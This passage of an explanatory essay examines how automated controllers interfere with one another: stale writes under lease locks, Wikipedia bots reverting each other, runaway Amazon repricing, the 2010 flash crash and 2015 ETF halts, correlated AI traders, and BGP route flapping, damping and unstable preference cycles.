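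Before writing to an endpoint, an Enactor had to get a lock, which is a temporary exclusive right to make changes. Each endpoint had its own lock with an expiry time, and Howard said the locks worked properly throughout. The delayed Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait. When it finally got one, it wrote an obsolete plan. The lock ensured that only one Enactor at a time changed an endpoint, but the delayed Enactor had chosen its plan before it got the lock. Choosing the newest plan after getting the lock would have avoided the error, provided the Enactor finished before the lock expired.

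A lease is a lock that expires. The expiry prevents a crashed program from blocking the others forever, but it also creates a risk. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains this risk with two programs that update one file. The first program gets the lease and then pauses, perhaps because its computer is busy freeing memory. The lease expires, and the second program gets it and writes the file. The first program then resumes and, without detecting that its lease has expired, writes its older version over the second program's.

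Checking the lease just before writing does not solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write after the program has sent it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which network delays reached about 90 seconds. A longer lease makes the error rarer, but other programs then wait longer after a crash. etcd, a data store that many systems use for locks, includes two small programs that let users reproduce the problem.

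The remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program gets the lease. The program must include its token with every write. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34. Once the store has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. The store has to make this check because the paused program cannot detect that its write is late.

Fencing tokens of this kind would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage. The delayed Enactor got its lock after the second one had finished with the endpoint, so it would have had the higher token, and the directory would have accepted plan 110. The plan number would have worked as a token because it shows how old the information is rather than who got the lock last.

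### Wikipedia's bots

Overwriting can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. Wikipedia's volunteers run programs, called bots, that fix spelling, undo vandalism and keep links up to date. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

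On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, compared with an average of 3 for humans. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots often undid each other's edits, sometimes for years, and suggested that the bots' owners lacked a formal way to coordinate.

The counts look less alarming given that bots edit far more than people, and reverts made up a smaller share of the bots' edits. The gap between the Portuguese and German editions also disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues allowed for the number of edits. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata, a shared database, began to take over those links in 2013, and they believed the conflict had since ended.

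In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) questioned whether most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflicts. They collected 924,945 such reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the other bot never reverted back. Half of the article reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old.

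Geiger and Halfaker studied individual cases and sorted the reverts by the short explanations that bots attach to their edits. Routine maintenance of links and redirects accounted for 95.8% of the article reverts. They estimated that about 0.5% were real conflicts, in which bots had incompatible instructions about an article's content, with an upper limit of 4%.

A redirect is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counted as one bot reverting another, although both were running the same code and had correctly followed the human editors' changes. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by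 other bots in 20 days. Wikidata had made the links added in those edits redundant, and Wikipedia had approved their removal.

The two studies cover different periods, and the removal of old links in 2013 raised the share of routine reverts in the later one. Geiger and Halfaker were also long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. But they published their data, code and samples of the edits, and the samples show that a count of reverts alone cannot measure conflict.

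### Telling conflict from correction

Geiger and Halfaker did find genuine conflicts between bots. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote links in a long form, while FrescoBot shortened such links across the encyclopedia. FrescoBot edited the lists every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before someone noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem. Two other bots, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II, made 41 reverts on a single page in four days. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference, and AnomieBOT then repaired the damage.

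Speed and repetition are only rough signs of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker selected article reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and where the same two bots had more than one revert between them on the page. Of these 30,642 reverts, 3,007 were known or possible conflicts, so an alarm based on both signs would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. A shorter time limit would have reduced the false alarms, but a limit of a week or two would also have missed FrescoBot's reverts, which came every month or two.

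A more useful question is whether the bots would stop if nothing else changed. Xqbot and DarknessBot edited the redirect because people had renamed the article, and they would have stopped if the renaming had. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have continued indefinitely on a list that no person touched. KEDA and ArgoCD likewise kept changing the number of Pods back and forth while the service was idle. Engineers can often test this by pausing one controller and watching whether the record settles, but even if it does, they still won't know which of the two values was right.

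The reasons controllers record for their changes also help, but they can be wrong. While Cyberbot II was deleting references, its explanation still read "Rescuing 1 sources". Reverts can point to such faults even when bots don't conflict. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane studied four bots' edits from January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. However, people were undoing many edits by RonBot, which had wrongly marked footballers' articles as lacking a playing position. In a sample of 20 of these reverts, 18 appeared to be due to the malfunction.

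Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, though some conflicts went unnoticed for years. Each bot has a named operator who must answer complaints, and administrators can block a bot that causes problems. Cyberbot II's developer switched it off soon after editors reported the deletions, then fixed the bug and restarted it.

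## Pricing and trading algorithms that react to one another

Programs can also interfere with each other without writing to the same record. Each seller on Amazon controls only the price of its own listing, but many sellers use software that sets that price based on a competitor's. In April 2011, two such programs raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million.

### Two booksellers

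Eisen (2011), *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of a biology laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology classic from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the listings for more than a week and worked out how the two sellers of new copies set their prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

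Each seller's rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. Some buyers might pay bordeebook extra because it had an unusually large number of good ratings, and a 27% markup would cover the cost of the book and leave a profit.

If bordeebook's price is b at the start of a day, the two updates give:

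profnath's new price = 0.9983 × b

bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b = 1.2684 × b

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. A copy that started at $134.97 would cost about $1,500 after ten days, $169,000 after thirty and $19.7 million after fifty. The growth rate depends only on the product of the two multipliers. If profnath had undercut by 25%, the product would have been 0.95 and both prices would have fallen by about 5% a day towards zero, which is the only price that satisfies both rules in either case.

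Each bookseller's program takes the other's output as its input, so their multipliers are multiplied together, whereas the gains of the two heat pumps are added.

Neither program compared its result with anything outside the loop, such as the used copies at $35.54. A maximum price of $200 in bordeebook's program would have stopped the growth, with profnath settling at $199.66. Giving the competitor's price less weight could also have stopped it. If each seller had averaged its formula's result with a fixed estimate of $100 for the book's value, the product of the multipliers would have dropped to 0.32, and the prices would have settled at about $110 and $120.

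The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, so the climb could have begun again if profnath had gone back to its old rule.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, programs trade with each other automatically, so people can lose money at once when the programs' reactions to one another distort a price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in under five minutes, although no news explained the drop, and recovered most of the loss within 15 minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their final findings, dated 30 September 2010.

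The fall began in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to make a profit that offsets losses if the shares fall. Worries about Europe had already unsettled the market that day, and fewer traders than usual were offering to buy.

At 2:32 pm Eastern time the investment company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' description, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. According to the staff report, an earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading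 and programs that also considered price and time.

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is normally cautious, because the program slows down in a quiet market and can sell more in a busy one without standing out. But this works only if high volume means that many people want to buy.

Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and keep only small holdings. They bought contracts from the large seller and soon resold them, often to each other. The staff report found that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each resale counted as volume, and the selling program sold more as volume rose.

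### From volume to selling to more volume

A simple model makes the loop easier to follow. Let n be the number of times a contract changes hands before it reaches someone who keeps it:

contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × volume in the last minute

volume this minute = other trading + n × contracts sold this minute

The table assumes other trading of 20,000 contracts a minute. It gives the number that the program sells, rounded to the nearest ten.

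| Minute | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 2,610 | 3,740 |
| 3 | 1,980 | 2,970 | 5,840 |
| 4 | 1,980 | 3,140 | 8,110 |

If each contract is traded only once, to a buyer who keeps it, the program's sales settle at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. With five trades per contract, they settle at about 3,270. With twelve, each contract sold leads the program to sell 1.08 more in the next minute, so sales speed up until the order is complete. Sales keep accelerating like this above 1/0.09, or about eleven, trades per contract. The real market was more complicated, because volume also rose as people and programs reacted to the falling price.

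The program sold faster after prices began to recover than while they were falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the price reached its lowest point at 2:45:28, or roughly 2,600 a minute. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the firm the regulators singled out sold from 2:32 to 2:51, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 contracts at around 7,000 a minute. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had come back. A price limit would have stopped the program when buyers were scarce, whereas selling a fixed number of contracts per minute would only have kept its pace from depending on trading volume.

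### From futures to shares

High-frequency traders could absorb only a small part of the order. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Slower firms whose business was also buying and reselling held at most 1,500. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

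Other traders had been buying the cheap E-minis while selling shares in the same companies, or units of a fund that holds those shares. This practice, called arbitrage, profits from a difference between two prices and normally keeps them close together. That afternoon it also spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, had designed it for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard pauses trading when filling these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then set a new price by auction. E-mini prices stopped falling and soon began to recover.

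Share trading continued without a pause, and some shares fell further after the E-mini had started to recover. The staff report found that many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too fast, so few serious offers remained. The only offers left for some orders were placeholders, called stub quotes, that nobody had expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these orders came from private investors.

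### Disagreement over the causes

CME Group (2010) denied that the large order had caused the crash. The order made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and Waddell & Reed sold more than half of it while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group had a commercial interest in defending its market, but these figures are compatible with the regulators' account.

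The program's share of total volume does not settle the question, because total volume counts a contract again each time a fast trader resells it. Kirilenko and colleagues instead looked at traders who ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in that period, so the gap would have disappeared without it if everyone else had traded the same way. The program's share was small at the worst moment partly because its rule tied its sales to 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 5% of the new.

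Kirilenko and colleagues identified 15 high-frequency trading accounts that handled 34% of the volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship stayed the same while prices fell, though it changed for the 189 slower intermediaries. The fast programs could therefore add to the fall without malfunctioning or switching strategy, because their usual practice of keeping small holdings was enough to make them sell when others were selling too.

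The study describes what these traders did but does not measure how prices would have moved without them. It is also not fully independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff report used an early version of their analysis.

Later research mostly supports the view that the large order mattered, but suggests that other factors contributed. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with those a model predicted from the amounts sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which suggests that the speed of selling made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, found signs that arbitrage between markets had broken down. Waddell & Reed then depended on buyers in the futures market alone, at great cost, even though other markets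 offered better prices for almost the same thing.

In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders see selling pressure that does not exist. Such orders are false measurements for trading programs that read the list of waiting orders. CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's software had applied close to $200 million of downward pressure for more than two hours before the crash and had contributed to the conditions that led to it. CME Group (2015) repeated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash.

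Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. CFTC (2016) said he had admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them with other cases.

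His admission establishes that he manipulated the market that day, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every change in the list of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They found many sell orders far from the current price, consistent with Sarao's method, but such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash and considered the large order and the nervous market enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some programs had reacted to the distant orders, because the programs' rules are secret. Sarao also manipulated prices on at least eleven other days without anything comparable happening.

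### Did the pause work?

CME Group credited the five-second pause with the recovery and urged regulators to require similar pauses in all share markets. The timing fits, since prices had been falling until the pause and rose almost immediately afterwards. Such a pause could plausibly help because buyers get time to notice the low price and the auction matches their orders against all the waiting sellers at once, so a few sales can no longer push the price through a gap in the list of orders.

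Aldrich and colleagues also suggested that traders may have withdrawn because they did not trust the data, and returned once they could tell which prices were old. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 arrived later and later, so traders saw old prices as if they were current. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterward. The pause and the marking came so close together that the timing alone cannot separate their effects. Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary and said the market might have needed both.

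### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops activity once a limit is crossed. US share markets have had market-wide circuit breakers since the late 1980s. Under the version in force since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The limits in force on 6 May 2010 were higher, and the market did not reach them that day.

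After the crash, the exchanges and regulators added limits for individual shares. A price band sets the lowest and highest prices at which a share may trade, based on its average price over the last five minutes. For shares in large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below that average. A share with an average price of $40 can therefore trade between $38 and $42, and an order to sell at one cent waits. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

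The band moves with the average, so it slows a large fall but does not prevent it, giving people time to react. A share that has really lost half its value will reach its new price after a series of pauses, during which its owners cannot sell.

Each band follows the price of one share or fund, regardless of whether related ones are trading, which became a problem in August 2015.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

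On Monday, 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a worldwide fall linked to worries about China's economy. Exchange-traded funds were the worst affected. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and investors trade its units on an exchange throughout the day. Arbitrage keeps the price of a unit close to the value of the basket. If the unit is cheaper, traders buy it and sell the shares, and if it is more expensive, they do the opposite.

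To do this, traders have to know what the shares are worth. According to the SEC staff findings in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not begin trading on time at the New York Stock Exchange, because safeguards against a disorderly opening had delayed them. The funds were already trading, and their prices fell fast and hit their own price bands, which led to pauses. Of the 1,278 pauses, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, a group made up mostly of such funds, for an average of more than three each.

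Suppose a fund's basket was worth $100 on Friday, and half of it has opened 6% lower while the other half has no price yet. The basket is worth $94 if the unpriced shares have also fallen 6%, $97 if they have not fallen, and $89.50 if they have fallen 15%. A trader cannot sell the unpriced shares to cover the risk, so one who wants to avoid a loss will offer less than $89.50 for the basket. Investors who sell in a hurry have to accept that price. The fund's price then reaches the edge of its permitted band and trading in the fund pauses, so anyone who uses that price to value something else no longer has it.

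Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, as saying that some products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. The safeguards had worked as designed for each share and each fund, but together they removed the prices that arbitrage depends on. According to the law firm Katten's summary of the SEC's research note, SEC staff also pointed to the lack of a common approach among exchanges.

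Missing prices do not explain all of that morning's volatility. A large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on schedule. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause, so the pauses did not cause trouble everywhere. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* nevertheless reports that the SEC, in its study, blamed both the opening procedures and the trading rules for making matters worse, and NYSE accepted in *Strengthening U.S. equity* that the safeguards needed to be stronger.

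The exchanges changed several rules over the next two years. If a share opens without a trade, its band now starts from the previous closing price instead of the midpoint between the first offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any realistic value. After a pause, other exchanges can't resume trading a share until its home exchange has held a reopening auction. If too many sellers remain for the buyers available, the home exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range of prices it will accept. The New York Stock Exchange also abolished a rule that let it open shares on turbulent days without first publishing the expected prices.

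These changes make a wrong price after a pause less likely, and they keep one exchange from restarting while another is still setting a price. They also make some pauses longer. The bands still apply to each share and fund separately, so a large fall can leave a fund trading while some of the shares it holds are paused.

### AI traders that act alike

Trading programs disrupt a market less if they make different mistakes. If 15 programs each decide independently and at random whether to buy or sell 200 contracts, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the typical surplus on one side is about 775 contracts. If all 15 use the same model and data, they may all sell at once, creating a surplus of 3,000 contracts even if no program reacts to the others.

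In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, that firms using more advanced AI for trading could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making a shock worse. The committee did not report a crash caused by AI traders.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of human traders. They report that the models relied mainly on private information and followed the crowd less than people did. However, instructions that explicitly guided the models to maximise profit could lead them to herd when following others was the profitable choice.

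These experiments test whether a model copies other traders, but programs can also end up on the same side of the market without copying. In the flash crash, the fast traders all kept small holdings, so they all had to sell soon after buying. Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a share market for *Can LLMs Trade?* and found that language models consistently followed the trading strategy in their instructions, whether that was looking for undervalued shares or following a trend. The simulated market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. If many firms gave their agents similar instructions, the agents could therefore trade alike even if each ignored the others. Using models from different companies would not prevent this.

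## Internet routers with incompatible preferences

The internet consists of thousands of separate networks, each run by a company or university that decides for itself how to send traffic to the others. Each network's options depend on what its neighbours have decided, so one change can set off many more. In the 1990s such chain reactions overloaded equipment across the internet, and the engineers' remedy sometimes cut off working networks. Some combinations of preferences also leave the networks with no stable set of choices.

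### Routes and private preferences

Routers, the machines that forward internet traffic, exchange routes between networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to its neighbours. Each neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own network number, so the announcement lists every network along the path. Routers reject any path that already includes their own network, because traffic would loop. When a path stops working, the network that announced it sends a withdrawal.

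*Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) describes how a router handles a route announcement. The router applies the operator's rules about which routes to consider, picks one route for each block of addresses, and then applies further rules about which neighbours to tell. It ranks routes by the operator's preference and uses path length only to break ties. An operator can therefore choose a long path through a cheap partner over a short path through an expensive one. Many operators are unwilling to reveal these preferences.

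A router is a controller that reads its neighbours' announcements, compares the routes using its operator's ranking and switches to a better route if there is one. It announces each switch to its neighbours, which may then switch as well.

### Route flapping

A route "flaps" when it repeatedly disappears and returns, or keeps changing. In *Internet Routing Instability*, Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian (1998) spent nine months recording BGP messages at five large US exchange points, where networks exchange traffic. The internet's main routing tables then held about 45,000 blocks of addresses. Routers at its core exchanged three to six million updates a day, or roughly 125 for each block. On one day the recording equipment collected 30 million updates in six hours and then failed.

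Most of these updates reported no real change. On 1 February 1997, one provider announced 259 blocks at an exchange point and sent 2.4 million withdrawals for 14,112 blocks. This happened partly because one manufacturer's routers kept no record of what they had announced, so they sent withdrawals to neighbours that had never received the route. The manufacturer changed its software after seeing the results. But that fault could not explain why so many updates recurred every 30 or 60 seconds, and engineers disagreed about the cause.

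Heavy flapping could also spread from router to router. Neighbouring routers regularly exchange short messages to confirm that they are still running. An overloaded router sent these too late, so its neighbours treated it as broken, chose other paths and announced the changes to their own neighbours. When the router recovered, it had to exchange full routing tables again, and the extra load could overwhelm more routers. According to Labovitz and colleagues, several "route flap storms" within a year caused long outages for several million customers. Manufacturers later gave the confirmation messages priority over other traffic.

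### Damping

A router can limit flapping by waiting a fixed time before it passes on any change, but the wait would have to last tens of minutes or even hours, and it would delay changes to reliable routes just as much. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a more selective method, which manufacturers had already built into their products. It uses a route's recent history to predict whether it will remain stable.

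The router keeps a penalty for each route it receives from a neighbouring network and increases it when the route changes. Between changes, the penalty decays by half in each half-life H:

P(t) = P0 × 2^(−t/H)

If the penalty exceeds a suppression threshold, the router stops using the route. It uses the route again once the penalty falls below a lower reuse threshold. By default, routers from Cisco, a large manufacturer, added 1,000 to the penalty for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of path. The suppression threshold was 2,000, the reuse threshold was 750 and the penalty's half-life was 15 minutes. Suppression could last at most an hour.

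Suppose a neighbour withdraws a route three times at two-minute intervals and announces it again each time. In two minutes, the penalty decays to about 91% of its value, so it develops as follows:

after the second withdrawal: 1,000 × 0.912 + 1,000 = 1,912

after the third withdrawal: 1,912 × 0.912 + 1,000 = 2,743

The third withdrawal takes the penalty past 2,000. The time until the router can use the route again is:

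t = 15 × log2(2,743 / 750) = 28 minutes

A penalty of 3,000 leads to a wait of 30 minutes, and each doubling of the penalty adds 15 minutes. A penalty of 12,000 therefore leads to the maximum wait of one hour.

Slow flapping can escape suppression. If a route disappears exactly every 15 minutes, the penalty halves between withdrawals, so it approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it. Villamizar and colleagues therefore advise choosing a half-life much longer than the interval between the flaps the operator wants to stop.

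### How one withdrawal became many flaps

Damping was meant to leave generally reliable routes alone. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that it could suppress a route after a single failure. The paper's example has five networks, numbered 1 to 5, that all connect to one another. A destination can be reached only through network 1, and a sixth network, X, connects only to network 5.

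When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 still has older announcements from its other neighbours, such as a path through 2 and then 1. That path no longer works either, but the message that would reveal this has not arrived. Network 5 therefore switches to it and announces it. When the path proves invalid, network 5 tries a longer one, until it has none left. X receives four messages:

| Message from network 5 to X | Penalty added |
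|---|---|
| New path: 5, 2, 1 | 500 |
| New path: 5, 2, 3, 1 | 500 |
| New path: 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 500 |
| Route withdrawn | 1,000 |

Network 5 cannot simply delete every path that includes network 1, because a network sometimes withdraws a route from one neighbour for business reasons while the destination remains reachable through others.

The messages arrive within about a minute, so the penalty barely decays and ends up just under 2,500. X then suppresses the route for about 26 minutes. If network 1 repairs its fault after five minutes, X ignores the new announcement for another 20 minutes or so, even though the whole path works and X has no other route.

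In simulations, Mao and colleagues had network 1 withdraw the route and announce it again 500 seconds later. Without damping, all the networks could use the route again in less than 30 seconds. With damping, the delay grew with the number of connected networks and reached an hour in large groups.

The result also depended on another safeguard. Routers normally wait 30 seconds between announcements of the same route, which lets them skip announcing some intermediate choices. When Mao and colleagues shortened this wait to five seconds, more of those choices reached X and the suppression lasted longer. Halving the penalty for a change of path shortened the suppression, and it took a larger group of networks to trigger it.

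Tests on the real internet produced the same pattern. In *Route flap damping*, Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002) used a block of addresses that its operator announced and withdrew at fixed times, two hours apart. After one withdrawal at 18:00 on 10 August, a distant observation point received four new paths, a withdrawal, another announcement and a final withdrawal. Under Cisco's settings, the penalty would have passed 2,000 at 18:03:35 and reached 3,694 a minute later, and a router would have ignored the route until about 18:39.

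Bush and colleagues warned that a company could not protect itself by connecting to several providers, because the extra connections give routers more paths to try. But Mao and colleagues found in simulations that more alternative paths did not always make suppression more likely, and that the arrangement of the connections also mattered.

Damping at one router also interfered with damping at others. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping for a long time. After a single flap in their simulations, wrongly suppressed routes accounted for only 30% of the delay. Routers released the suppressed route at different times, and each release triggered updates that affected damping at other routers.

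### Changing advice to operators

RIPE, a forum for network operators in Europe, had published recommended damping settings so that networks would treat the same route alike. In 2006 it concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease", retracted those settings and advised operators to stop using damping. It cited a measurement in which a single route withdrawal had produced 41 BGP events a few networks away. Routers had also become much more powerful, so flapping was no longer a serious load on their processors.

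However, a small number of address blocks continued to flap rapidly. In later guidance, RIPE cited measurements that Pelsser and colleagues presented in 2011. In those measurements, 3% of the blocks caused 36% of all updates, and 0.01% caused 10%. The usual threshold of 2,000 reduced updates by 47% but suppressed 14% of all blocks at some point during the experiment. Much higher thresholds still reduced updates and suppressed far fewer blocks. RIPE therefore recommended using damping again, with a threshold of at least 6,000.

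At two-minute intervals, a route now has to disappear nine times rather than three before the penalty exceeds the threshold. The penalty of 3,694 in the August test would have been well below it. The higher threshold works because the worst routes flap far more often than routers change paths after an ordinary failure. But operators have to accept more updates from moderately unstable routes, and any route whose penalty passes 6,000 stays suppressed for at least 45 minutes. RIPE hesitated to change the default in existing routers because operators who relied on it might suddenly have to handle more routes and updates.

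### Three networks that never settle

After an ordinary failure, routers eventually run out of alternative routes and stop switching. In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), Griffin and Wilfong described three networks that keep switching routes forever, even though no link has failed and every router works correctly. They called this example the "bad gadget".

Networks A, B and C each have a direct link to network D. A prefers to reach D through B rather than directly, perhaps because that route is cheaper. B prefers to go through C, and C prefers to go through A. Each ranks any route with more than one intermediate network below its direct link.

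| Step | What happens | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three use their direct links | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A switches to its preferred route through B | through B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B switches to C, so A loses its route and returns to its direct link | direct | through C | direct |
| 3 | C switches to A, so B returns to its direct link | direct | direct | through A |
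| 4 | A switches to B, so C returns to its direct link | through B | direct | direct |

Step 4 leaves the networks exactly where they were after step 1, and the cycle starts again.

No other order of events would help, because no stable arrangement exists. A goes through B whenever B uses its direct link, and uses its own direct link whenever B does not. In a stable arrangement, one of the two would therefore use its direct link and the other would not. The same applies to B and C, and to C and A. But with three networks and only two kinds of route, at least two networks must use the same kind.

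With only two networks that each prefer to go through the other, two arrangements are stable. Either A uses its direct link and B goes through A, or the reverse. The networks can oscillate if both always switch at the same moment, but they settle as soon as one acts alone. Random delays would therefore solve the problem for two networks, as taking turns did for the two heat pumps, but not for the three networks in the bad gadget.

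Damping does not stop the oscillation either. Griffin and Wilfong observed that it would only make the oscillation run in "slow motion", because the switching resumes once routers release the suppressed routes. Operators would also be unable to identify the cause, since this flapping looks the same as flapping from a broken router or cable.

### Why checking preferences is difficult

A group of networks can work well for years and then become a bad gadget when one link fails. In an example that Griffin and Wilfong called "Surprise", three networks have stable routes to a popular website through a fast network. Each has also chosen a neighbour as its backup, but one of these choices is out of date because staff have not revised it since a link was upgraded. When the fast network loses its link to the website, all three switch to their backups at once, and their preferences form the same circle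 as those of A, B and C.

In principle, a central office could collect every network's preferences and look for such circles. Companies would have to disclose their preferences and keep the records up to date. Even with complete records, the office would have no known fast general method for deciding whether a stable arrangement exists, a problem that Griffin and Wilfong proved is NP-hard. It would also have to repeat the check for possible link failures.

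Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) showed in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* that routers can oscillate forever only if a pattern they called a dispute wheel is present. A dispute wheel is a circle of networks in which each has its own route but ranks it no higher than a route that goes through the next network in the circle and then follows that network's own route. Without a dispute wheel, exactly one stable arrangement exists, and the routers will reach it whatever order they act in. Routers can sometimes settle even with a dispute wheel, but in one of the paper's examples they may oscillate for any length of time first.

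Labovitz and colleagues, and Griffin and Wilfong a year later, knew of no case where conflicting preferences had caused a persistent oscillation on the real internet. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because operators keep their preferences private and such an oscillation looks like an equipment fault. But if conflicts were rare, the networks' business relationships could explain why.

### The Gao and Rexford conditions

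Gao and Rexford showed that simple rules for each network can guarantee stability without a central authority. Most connections between networks follow one of two kinds of contract. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic between their customers for free. Under the rules, a network decides what to do with a route based on which neighbour announced it.

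| Route comes from | Preference | Announce it to |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Above all peer and provider routes | Everyone |
| A peer | Below all customer routes | Customers only |
| A provider | Below all customer routes | Customers only |

Operators can rank routes from different customers however they like, and they can do the same with routes from peers and providers. The rules also suit operators' finances, because a network does not have to pay a customer to carry traffic and has no reason to carry traffic between two of its providers for free.

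Stability also requires a hierarchy in which no network is a provider, even indirectly, to its own provider. This usually holds because networks buy access from larger ones. A city network might buy from a regional network, which buys from a national one, and the national network is very unlikely to buy from the city network.

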